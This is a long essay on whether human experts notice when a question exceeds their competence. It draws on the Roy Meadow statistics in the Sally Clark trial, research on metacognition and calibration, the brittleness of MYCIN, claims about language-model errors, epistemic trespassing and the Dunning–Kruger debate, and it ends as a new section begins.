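# Do human experts recognize when they leave their competence?

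## What it means to notice the edge of one's competence

Experts, meaning people with substantial training and experience in a field, sometimes face questions that their training has not prepared them to answer. People often claim that human experts handle such questions better than machines do. On this view, machines are brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply and without warning just outside the conditions they were designed for. A human expert is supposed to notice that the problem is unfamiliar and then slow down, hedge or pass it to someone else. Psychologists study this ability as metacognition, which covers both judging one's own knowledge and acting on that judgement.

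A criminal trial in England shows what can happen when an expert doesn't notice the edge of his competence. In November 1999 Sally Clark stood trial for the murder of her two infant sons, and the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified for the prosecution. According to the 2003 appeal judgment in *R v Clark*, counsel put to Meadow a figure from a government-funded study: in a family like the Clarks, the risk of one cot death (sudden infant death syndrome) was 1 in 8,543. Asked about the risk of two, Meadow replied that you multiply 1 in 8,543 by itself, which gives about 1 in 73 million. He later likened it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time.

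Multiplying the two risks is valid only if the deaths are independent, so that one cot death in a family leaves the chance of another unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) pointed out that nobody had shown this and that there were strong reasons to doubt it, since unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths. The mathematician Ray Hill went back to the same study and found five double cot deaths among 470,000 births. Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* reported that, after adjusting for parents who had declined interviews, he put the chance of two in a family at around 1 in 84,000, nearly 870 times the chance Meadow gave. Five cases give only a rough estimate, but random variation in a count of five amounts to a factor of two or three, which is too small to explain the difference.

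The question sounded like one for a paediatrician, because it concerned cot deaths and came from a report for which Meadow was writing the preface. To notice the edge of his competence, he would have had to see that the answer depended on whether the two deaths were independent, and that his medical training had not taught him how to determine this.

He would then have had to act on it. *Providing witness statements or expert evidence as part of legal proceedings*, the current guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, says that doctors should explain when a question is outside their expertise and decline to answer it. If they have to answer anyway, they should make the limits of their knowledge clear. The 2020 wording of *Expert's duty to the court*, the rule for criminal courts in England and Wales, requires experts giving evidence in person to draw the court's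 attention to any such question. Both duties depend on the expert noticing that the question is outside their expertise, so they are little use when the expert does not notice.

### Two kinds of edge

Experts can leave their competence in two ways, which differ in how much warning they get. One is to cross a field boundary, the line between their own subject and another. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon who treats only adult hips and knees can tell from the words "child" and "elbow" alone that a child's elbow is outside that practice.

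Experts can also reach the edge of their competence within their own field, when a problem looks like their usual work but exceeds what they can do. For example, a rare condition in an adult hip can look like ordinary wear and arrive with the same label as the routine cases, so nothing alerts the doctor. Some researchers on medical training think that this is the kind that matters in practice. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) reports Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr's argument that doctors rarely need to rate their overall ability, but do need to pick out the particular cases that call for slowing down.

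The Clark trial also had a hard case of this sort, over how the younger boy, Harry, had died. The pathologist who did the post-mortem gave shaking as the cause. Four other doctors would have recorded the cause as "unascertained", and a fifth thought there was too little data to know. The question was a medical one for all six, and five of them declined to give an answer that the evidence did not support. Years later the defence discovered laboratory results it had not known about at the trial. One specialist thought they pointed to an overwhelming bacterial infection. Other doctors disputed that reading, so we can't simply conclude that the five were right, though their answer did allow for the possibility of an infection.

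The boundaries of a field are not always obvious. Meadow's question was nominally within his own subject, and one step in the reasoning lay outside it. At Clark's first appeal, in 2000, the court rejected a complaint that he had strayed beyond his expertise, reasoning that his conclusions rested on the medical and circumstantial evidence. A McKinsey Quarterly interview with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein includes the remark that people have expertise in some domains and not in others, so experts "don't know exactly where the boundaries ...". Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, uses criteria outside the expert's mind to find those boundaries. It concludes that judging how far to trust an intuition requires asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

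### Monitoring and acting

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave psychology its usual terms for this, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* still uses. They divide thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the work itself, such as recalling a fact, reading a slide or multiplying two numbers. The meta-level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and it includes the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one has not yet retrieved. Control is the flow down, by which a person starts, continues or stops what they are doing. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

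Fraundorf and colleagues describe monitoring and control in a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient. The doctor monitors by asking whether the relevant facts come to mind and whether she has treated similar patients. She then exercises control by choosing to treat the patient, look something up, or refer.

Monitoring and control can each fail while the other works. Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as logically independent of control because control yields no information. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A witness is in that position when they have a private doubt but answer anyway because counsel is waiting and the jury is watching.

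They also describe the reverse, a mechanism that issues commands and gets no feedback. This can work well at a field boundary. A surgeon with a fixed policy of referring every child does the right thing without examining their own knowledge each time. The policy works because the word "child" triggers it. No one can write a policy of referring the hips that only look ordinary, so inside the field either the expert has to monitor their own knowledge or someone else has to check.

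It is often hard to tell from behaviour whether people failed to notice a limit or noticed it and didn't act on it. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of getting everything right on a later test. They recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned the items, or they may have known they weren't ready but had enough of studying. Nelson and Narens ask for more work on the role of motivation.

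The same doubt applies to Meadow, though the evidence leans towards a failure of monitoring. Marcovitch's *Some relief for expert witnesses* reports that the High Court judge who later reviewed his conduct accepted that he had relied honestly on his understanding of the figures. Meadow himself later said that he was quoting the statistics, not pretending to be a statistician, a remark that became the title of a page on CAUSEweb, a site for statistics teachers (*I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician*). So he knew in general that he was no statistician, but this apparently did not make him doubt himself when a question called for it, although a transcript cannot establish what he was thinking.

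### Measuring it

Researchers usually measure monitoring by having people answer questions and state how likely each answer is to be right. They need not assume these statements are accurate. Nelson and Narens compare them to a telescope that an optician examines to learn what it shows correctly and how it distorts.

Suppose that a tax lawyer (an invented one) answers 60 questions on tax law and 40 on patent law:

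| | Questions | Stated confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 60 | 90% | 54 | 90% | 0 points |
| Patent law | 40 | 85% | 22 | 55% | 30 points |
| All | 100 | 88% | 76 | 76% | 12 points |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The lawyer is perfectly calibrated in tax law but poorly calibrated in patent law. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. The lawyer's overconfidence is 12 points overall, but it is zero in tax law and 30 points in patent law. The lawyer was less confident outside tax law, but confidence fell by only 5 points while accuracy fell by 35.

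Discrimination is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The lawyer's confidence averages 88.6% on the 76 right answers and about 86.3% on the 24 wrong ones. This gap of just over 2 points arises entirely because the lawyer is more confident in tax law than in the other subject. Within tax law, the lawyer states 90% confidence on both the 54 right answers and the six wrong ones. This confidence is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, so the lawyer does not flag the hard cases within the field.

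A person can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), whose own experiments are on language models, gives the extreme example of a person who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, which is perfect discrimination. If the tax lawyer did this with the same 76 right answers, average confidence would be almost 100%, or nearly 24 points too high. A lawyer who instead stated 76% on every question would be perfectly calibrated overall but would give no hint of which answers to check.

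The difference matters to anyone who uses the answers. A colleague who knows the habits of the lawyer in the table can recheck every answer given at 85%, and those 40 checks will find 18 of the 24 errors. A stranger who rechecks only answers below 80% will find none. Discrimination is closer than calibration to noticing an edge, but if the expert is not calibrated, others need some familiarity with the expert to interpret it. Fraundorf and colleagues, who call discrimination "resolution", think that doctors probably need both, and that researchers have done too little to compare them.

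*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure of the precision of one's beliefs. Asking for confidence question by question, as in the table, mixes overestimation with excessive precision, because being too sure of a single answer is both at once. But people can overestimate themselves without overrating themselves relative to others. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. An expert working in an unfamiliar field may therefore sincerely say that the specialists know better and still be far too confident in the answer that follows.

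People can overestimate how well they did without being vain. In Moore and Healy's theory, people have only a rough impression of their performance, so they reasonably combine it with what they expected beforehand, and their estimate falls between the two. Suppose the tax lawyer came to patent law expecting the usual 90% and had an accurate but faint impression of getting 55%. An estimate of 85% would mean the lawyer gave that impression one-seventh of the weight.

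### Three parts of graceful failure

An expert's failure can be graceful because the errors are modest, because the expert flags them, or because other people catch them before they do harm. Keeping errors modest may require only general knowledge that carries over from one subject to the next, without any self-knowledge. To flag errors, experts must monitor their own work and act on what they notice. For other people to catch errors, the expert only needs to work where someone competent is looking and has the power to intervene.

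In the Clark case the error was enormous and Meadow did not flag it. Other people did see it, and early. An editor of the infant-death study told the jury that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification, and the judge warned the jury about relying on statistics. The jury convicted. At the first appeal the court knew the arguments against squaring, thought the precise figures unimportant, and upheld the verdicts. The Royal Statistical Society protested a year after that. Clark's second appeal succeeded only in January 2003, and on a different ground, the failure of the prosecution's pathologist to disclose evidence. According to the Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), the judges in 2003 indicated that the statistics would "in all probability" have been enough as well. (Meadow's own case ended in his favour. The General Medical Council found him guilty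 of serious professional misconduct in 2005, the High Court overturned the finding, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court by a majority, as the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006) records.)

The parts also affect one another. A flag shows other people where to look, as the lawyer's 85% did for the colleague, and so makes their checking easier. That makes it easy to credit the wrong part. In a hospital where pharmacists stop every dangerous prescription, the doctors' mistakes do little harm, and a visitor might conclude that the doctors know their limits even if none of them has ever felt a doubt. If human error is tolerable mostly because experts flag their own mistakes, a machine without a usable sense of its limits lacks the main safeguard, but if it is tolerable mostly because of people like the pharmacists, they could check a machine's prescriptions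 too.

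## The view that experts sense their limits and machines do not

The belief that human experts sense their limits and machines don't is older than language models. It developed among people who built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, was built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms, suspected bacteria and laboratory results, and it applied the rules that matched their answers to recommend a course of antibiotics. According to *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981), it contained 450 rules and another 500 to 1,000 individual facts.

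According to *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), MYCIN outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians within its subject. It equalled specialists in bacterial diseases when they had to work in the same way as the program.

Critics worried about how expert systems performed outside their subject. Buchanan, who had helped to build MYCIN, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the features of the expert systems of the day. He wrote that they gave users little help in deciding whether a new problem suited them, and noted that Socrates had considered knowing when not to claim expertise a mark of wisdom. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the programs "brittle", by which he meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations".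 He blamed both problems on their lack of common sense. When he asked experts in the area whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it did not know its own limits.

### A cholera patient and a Chevrolet

McCarthy gives an example that anyone with access to the program could reproduce. When a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, so treating the diarrhoea is urgent. MYCIN could not work this out because it could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not illness or death.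 It therefore handled the infection only as bacteria to kill, and gave no warning.

Buchanan notes that when too many facts about a patient were missing, MYCIN displayed a warning that it could not reach a reliable conclusion. If the doctor typed in a bacterium that researchers had come to understand only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it displayed "unrecognized response". Both warnings depended on a problem with the input. In the cholera case the input was acceptable, but the program lacked knowledge about keeping the patient alive and had no way to detect that gap. As with human experts, an unknown name could trigger a warning when a hard case that looked familiar did not.

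Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, retell a story they credit to Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha. A user asks a program that diagnoses skin diseases about a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more of them on the trunk than elsewhere. The user answers yes, reddish-brown and no, and the program diagnoses measles. It lacked the common-sense knowledge that "inanimate objects don't get diseases".

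The story is weaker evidence than the cholera case because Panton and colleagues don't name the program, and because a doctor given only those three answers might think of measles too. A doctor would do better mainly by looking at the patient or asking a question that was not on the list.

### What the builders said about people

The builders said less about the human half of the comparison. The fullest account is in *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), which introduced a project to give computers a vast store of everyday knowledge. According to the paper, human performance declines gradually, because people whose expert knowledge doesn't apply draw on increasingly general knowledge. They do so reluctantly, since general knowledge is less powerful. Some of it is encyclopaedia facts, and some is common sense, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also borrow from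 remote fields by analogy, so a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and look for a way to contain it.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, similarly write that experts handle common cases with specialised knowledge and tend to reason from fundamentals only in difficult and unusual ones. MYCIN could not reason from fundamentals because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them.

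This might explain why people's errors are modest, but it doesn't show that people notice when they have left their expertise. The reluctance that Lenat and colleagues mention suggests some awareness. Yet someone can slide from expert knowledge into loose analogy without noticing, and their article gives examples of analogy leading people astray. In one, a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The adult example is cargo cults. Lenat and colleagues regard these as extreme cases of a mechanism that everyone uses all the time.

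Their evidence is also mostly about whether people use analogies, not how sure people are of the answers they get that way. They mention Thomas Edison's notes, which describe most of his inventions as starting out as analogues of earlier ones, and they invite readers to watch their own thinking for a few days.

The other writers mostly assumed that human experts sense their limits. McCarthy says that the physician in the cholera case "will presumably know" to treat the diarrhoea. He is very likely right, but cholera is a textbook disease, so the example provides little evidence about doctors at the edge of their knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues point to medicine's protocol for referring patients when a problem reaches the limits of a specialist's knowledge. The protocol shows that the profession expects doctors to notice those limits, but not how often they do.

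So the early comparison examined the programs and assumed the people. Researchers had given MYCIN and human specialists the same task within its subject, which is how they knew that it matched them. None of these writers reports a similar test at the edge. Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, a review from the 1980s, set 12 typical features of expert systems beside psychological findings about people, and knowing one's limits is not among the 12. (Elsewhere the review does pass on a list of kinds of human knowledge that programs lacked, which includes "meta-knowledge", or knowledge about one's own knowledge.)

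McCarthy did not think a program had to know its limits to be useful. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of his 1984 lecture, a questioner argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any. He also suspected that people doubted doctors could cope with the program's limitations partly because programmers tend to think their users are idiots. On this view, a program that can't flag its errors may still be safe if its user knows what it is for.

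### The same claim about language models

In January 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a new version of the comparison in their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argue that AI systems' errors differ from human errors in their weirdness rather than in their frequency or severity.

They make four claims about human errors. Errors tend to come at the edges of what someone knows, and most of us would make mistakes solving calculus problems. Errors also cluster, so a person who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. Tiredness and distraction change how often people make mistakes, in ways that others can predict. Finally, people often admit ignorance of the subjects in which they make mistakes, so someone who makes mistakes in calculus is also likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about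 it.

By contrast, they say, language models make errors at seemingly random times, and the errors don't cluster around particular topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It is also "just as confident when saying something completely wrong" as when saying something true.

This matters to Schneier and Sanders because societies have built their safeguards around human errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff mark a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. If models make mistakes in other places and at other times, people will need either models whose mistakes are more like their own or new ways of catching mistakes. One new way, which no human expert would put up with, is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly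 different words and combine the answers.

When errors cluster in one subject, checkers who focus on that subject can catch more of them with the same number of checks. Rechecking the hypothetical tax lawyer's 40 patent answers would catch 18 of the 24 errors, even if the lawyer felt equally sure of every answer. If the errors were scattered evenly over all 100 answers, 40 checks would catch about 10. Human errors could therefore be easier to catch than machine errors even if experts don't sense their limits, provided that human errors cluster and machine errors don't.

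The essay concedes some likenesses between people and models, though none in confidence. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, but they also alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. People also occasionally make random and incomprehensible mistakes, though the essay describes this as rare and adds that we tend not to put such people in charge of decisions.

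Both generations of critics complain that the machine gives no sign when it is wrong, but they disagree about where its errors fall. MYCIN's errors did cluster, in a sense, because it was reliable on the infections it was built for and unreliable on others. A doctor who had read the documentation could try to use it only for those infections. Schneier and Sanders object that a language model has no such boundary between where it is reliable and where it is not.

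McCarthy thought that programs failed to recognise their limits because they lacked common sense. Language models have learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text. For example, a model told that the patient is a Chevrolet will talk about rust. If these models are still as confident when wrong as when right, a lack of common sense can't fully explain why programs fail to recognise their limits.

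### The argument step by step

Together, the old and new versions give a five-premise argument that human experts fail more gracefully than machines at the edge of their competence.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Support that its holders offer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts usually notice when a question exceeds their competence. | Empirical | Everyday experience, such as people's reactions to calculus |
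| Experts who notice will say so or pass the question on. | Empirical | Everyday experience, and the referral protocol in medicine |
| Human errors cluster in predictable places, and machine errors are scattered. | Empirical | Everyday experience; only the 2025 version makes this claim |
| Machines give no usable sign when they are wrong. | Empirical | Worked failures and known rules for expert systems; general observation for language models |
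| Errors are easier to catch if they come with a sign or fall where people expect them. | Mostly reasoning | Existing safeguards, such as rotating dealers |

The claim about catching errors is the safest of these, as the lawyer's figures illustrate. The claim that machines give no sign is well supported for expert systems. Their builders had written the rules and could see that little in them dealt with the program's own scope, so a few worked examples of failure were enough to support the claim. Nobody can find a language model's limits by reading a list of rules, so researchers would have to measure whether its confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Schneier and Sanders offer no such measurements. They also describe the models of January 2025, and their description might not fit later ones.

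The conclusion depends most on the claim that experts notice when they leave their competence, at least if human failure is graceful because people flag their limits. This claim also has the least support. The calculus example is about people who are bad at calculus, most of whom know it and need only see the word "calculus" to recognize their limits. But an expert outside his field has good reason to be confident in general, and the question may look as if it falls within his field. Roy Meadow, for example, did not say "I don't know". Even when people do say it, they may be flagging a whole topic rather than a particular mistake, as the tax lawyer did with patent law.

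The essay also compares people and models in different situations. Its human example is a person facing a subject they know they are weak in, while its model may be asked about anything. A fairer comparison would put the same questions to both and ask how sure they were of each answer. To test the claim about experts, some of the questions would have to come from just outside their field, where they still have some reason to think they know the answer.

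## The view that expertise hides its own limits

On a second view, expertise can stop people from noticing where their competence ends. An expert who enters a new field lacks the knowledge needed to spot mistakes there, as any beginner does, but unlike most beginners also brings methods that have worked before and a habit of trusting them. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that the craftsmen of Athens knew their crafts, but that each thought himself wise about other important matters too because of his success in his craft.

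The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) retells Plato's story in *Epistemic Trespassing* and gives the habit its modern name. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the treatment did neither. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote the vitamin.

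### Questions that need two fields

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert who trespasses on another field may lack its evidence, its skills, or both. Roy Meadow is a rough example of someone with the evidence but not the skills. He had a figure for the risk of one cot death, but not the statistical training to know whether he could square it.

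Pauling crossed a fairly visible line between chemistry and medicine. Ballantyne is more worried about what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or techniques from several fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether people have free will was once a question for philosophers alone, but neuroscientists and psychologists now have evidence that bears on it. A philosopher who answers it may not realise that part of this familiar problem is now outside philosophy.

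In Ballantyne's argument, an expert who has judged that people are free learns that another field holds relevant evidence that she lacks or cannot interpret. She learns nothing new about freedom itself, but she does learn that she reached her judgement in an unreliable way. Unless she has some defence, this gives her a reason to be less confident, though Ballantyne doesn't say how much less.

He considers three defences and thinks that each works only occasionally:

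- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is a fair reason to ignore astrologers, but outsiders often dismiss good fields too. Ballantyne has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that a well-known problem in his own specialty was a waste of time.
- The expert's own evidence already settles the question. If so, the expert needs to explain why the other people working on it are still arguing.
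- The expert's skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences, and spends most of his effort on it.

Skills sometimes carry over between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But psychologists have found much less transfer between dissimilar tasks. In one study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle with the same structure about warfare. Trespassers also have no record of success in the new field to show that their skills work there. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, and whom we would want to hear play before believing the claim.

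He therefore recommends that experts either learn the other field or answer confidently only the questions their own field can settle. They may also say what would follow if the neuroscientists turned out to be right, or ask a colleague from the other field to check their answer. He thinks it is often fine to investigate a question beyond one's competence, and objects only to confident opinions about it.

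This advice can help only people who recognise that they are trespassing. DiPaolo (2022) argues that an account of what is wrong with trespassing should also cover people who don't acknowledge it. Ballantyne thinks that many trespassers don't realise they are trespassing, and uses psychology to explain why.

### One skill for answering and judging

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that in many subjects the skill needed to produce a right answer is also the skill needed to recognise one. People who don't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write ungrammatical sentences and see nothing wrong with them.

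In the most direct of their four studies, 140 Cornell undergraduates attempted ten logic problems. Each problem showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. In this example the answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. The lowest-scoring quarter solved 0.3 problems on average but believed they had solved 5.5.

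Half of the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the rest did an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone marked each answer on their own test right or wrong. Among the lowest scorers, the trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately on average, and the untrained students marked 3.5. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

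Kruger and Dunning think people sometimes notice their own incompetence. To overestimate their ability at a task, people must know enough to come up with an answer that seems right to them. Hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because most people would not know where to start. In golf, players can tell they hit a bad shot because they see where the ball went.

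This limit helps to explain why experts might be especially at risk. An expert in a neighbouring field may know enough to produce an answer but too little to check it. A chemist can reason about vitamin C as a molecule without knowing how to judge a treatment in patients. Meadow knew enough medicine and arithmetic to offer the court a figure, which someone who knew neither could not have done.

A familiar method can also make the wrong answer feel routine. Ballantyne describes a study in which experimenters included an odd question among schoolchildren's ordinary mathematics problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the children gave a number. One boy said he had answered 36 because that was the kind of thing you did in such problems, and that this was an easy one.

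Experts may also carry their opinion of themselves into other fields. In a 2025 talk, printed in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), David Dunning said that people judge how well they did on a task largely from what they already believe about their abilities. He described a science quiz at Cornell on which men and women did equally well. The men thought more highly of their scientific talent, and they were 20% more likely to volunteer for a science quiz show afterwards. If a successful chemist judges their own answer to a medical question this way, their confidence comes from their career in chemistry.

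That last step is an inference, because Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, not established experts on subjects outside their own field.

### The statistical objection

Critics have mostly attacked the best-known finding in the research, that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. Luck alone can produce a similar pattern. If 20 students each know half of a subject and say so, some might still score 70% on a short quiz and others 30%, purely by chance. The lowest scorers would then appear to have overestimated themselves by 20 points and the highest scorers to have underestimated themselves by 20, although all of them were right about what they knew. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

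Kruger and Dunning had already argued that luck should produce errors of about the same size at both ends, whereas their lowest scorers were nearly four times as far off as their highest. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explain the difference by adding a general tendency to think oneself better than average. (Krueger is a different psychologist from Kruger.) Raising everyone's guess by the same amount increases the errors at the bottom and reduces them at the top. In Krueger and Mueller's replication, the errors at the two ends became equal when they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the general bias.

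Kruger and Dunning's figures from another study show that the pattern can appear even when people have little self-knowledge. In that study, 45 students took a 20-question reasoning test and guessed, on average, that they had scored at the 61st percentile, or above 61% of their classmates. The last column shows the errors they would have made if they had all guessed 61.

| | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile | Error | Error if all had guessed 61 |
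|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12 | 62 | +50 | +49 |
| Highest quarter | 86 | 68 | −18 | −25 |

The two sets of errors are close, and the pattern would look much the same if nobody had any insight, so it can't show that low scorers have less insight than other people.

The training experiment is a better answer to the critics. The students did not retake the test, so luck cannot explain why those who had learned the method lowered their estimates. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a study by other researchers, cites that experiment and later work as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* argues that an artefact should distort everyone's estimates equally, whereas its autistic participants judged themselves more accurately than the others. This is a good reply to an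 explanation based on regression alone, but a weaker one to Krueger and Mueller, because the autistic participants might have been less inclined to think themselves better than average.

Newer studies avoid much of the difficulty by asking people how confident they are in each answer. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates a long series of visual puzzles. They ranked people's skill on one set of puzzles and measured how far they misjudged their scores on another, so that luck on the first set could not distort the result. The least skilled still overestimated their total scores the most. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. But they were less confident than the skilled, and in the analysis their low scores accounted for their overestimation, with no sign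 that poor insight had caused it.

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, found something similar when 537 British adults answered 30 true-or-false questions, mostly about viruses and disease. People who knew less were less sure of their answers, though they were little more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

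So the popular version, in which ignorant people are more confident than knowledgeable ones, looks wrong. But part of the argument about skill still holds, because people who lack knowledge have trouble telling which of their answers are wrong. An expert in a new field may therefore feel somewhat less sure of everything without knowing which answer to withdraw.

Krueger and Mueller's explanation is that people know little about how well they did and fall back on a flattering guess. If so, experts have more reason than most to guess high, so this explanation is not reassuring about them either. Moore and Healy's theory, in which people combine a weak impression of their performance with their prior expectations, would predict the same. None of these studies followed experts from a subject they knew well into one they did not, so they do not show how much experts' confidence falls when they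 leave their field.

### Who counts as a trespasser?

Some critics of the charge of trespassing object that fields overlap, so an expert can cross a boundary and still be competent. A kidney specialist who objects to a heart specialist's choice of drug because it would damage the patient's kidneys is doing the job properly. "Epistemic neighborliness" is a friendlier name for such crossings. Ballantyne accepts that boundaries are blurry and that people can be competent on both sides of them, but his critics think he is too suspicious of crossings.

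They have a point, especially in medicine and engineering, where people from different specialties could hardly work together without some overlap in competence. But the overlap has limits. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of an expert on the evolution of viruses, who will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. The kidney specialist likewise has to know where kidney problems stop and heart problems start. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but add that a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. The objection therefore shows that many experts are not trespassing, but it still depends on their knowing how far their competence extends.

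The economics writer Noah Smith raises two more objections in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. The first is that outsiders sometimes correct insiders. The mathematician John von Neumann made breakthroughs in economics, and early in the Covid-19 pandemic the journalist Zeynep Tufekci was right about the usefulness of masks when official health bodies were wrong. Smith also cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters for ideas on the problem of workers avoiding uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

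Novel ideas are not always good, and Smith concedes that the pandemic also produced plenty of cranks. Ballantyne could reply that an outsider can offer an idea without being confident in it. That reply is only partly convincing, because a hesitant outsider is easy to ignore. Smith's examples suggest that a community can benefit from overconfident outsiders, as long as someone checks their claims. The examples don't show that the outsiders could tell in advance whether they were right.

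Smith also objects that field boundaries can protect the people inside them. Experts largely certify one another, so a group can occupy a subject without having the knowledge it claims, which Smith calls epistemic squatting. He accuses one school of macroeconomists of this, saying its members cited each other's work and won Nobel prizes while their models bore little resemblance to reality. He also asks why Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion when Dawkins has spent at least a decade writing mainly about it.

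This is a strong objection to letting the members of a field decide who may speak about it. The objection matters less when anyone can check the answer. For example, whether the risk of two cot deaths is 1 in 73 million does not depend on which field has authority over the subject. Outsiders who say that a whole field has no rightful claim to its subject are judging work they may not know how to assess, so they too need the skill that Kruger and Dunning describe.

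### How common is it?

Pauling became the standard example because his failure was spectacular. If 990 of 1,000 chemists asked about vitamin C and cancer tell the questioner to see a doctor, nobody will write about them. The ten who answer may become famous, and a reader who knows only those ten will conclude that chemists can't tell where their competence ends. Smith's examples have the opposite bias, since we remember von Neumann's work in economics because it succeeded. We can't learn from either set of examples how often experts work outside their fields, or how often they are wrong when they do.

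Pauling's record is mixed. His campaign against atomic weapons also arguably took him beyond chemistry, and it won him a Nobel Prize. We also can't tell from the vitamin C case whether he recognized the limits of his expertise. He may never have doubted his ability to judge medical evidence, or he may have known he was an outsider and decided that the insiders were incompetent.

Separately, Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because researchers now face so many hybridized questions. But this shows only how many opportunities they have to trespass. A philosopher who meets ten such questions in a year might answer all of them with confidence, or consult a neuroscientist about every one.

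## The view that feedback and outside checks keep experts in bounds

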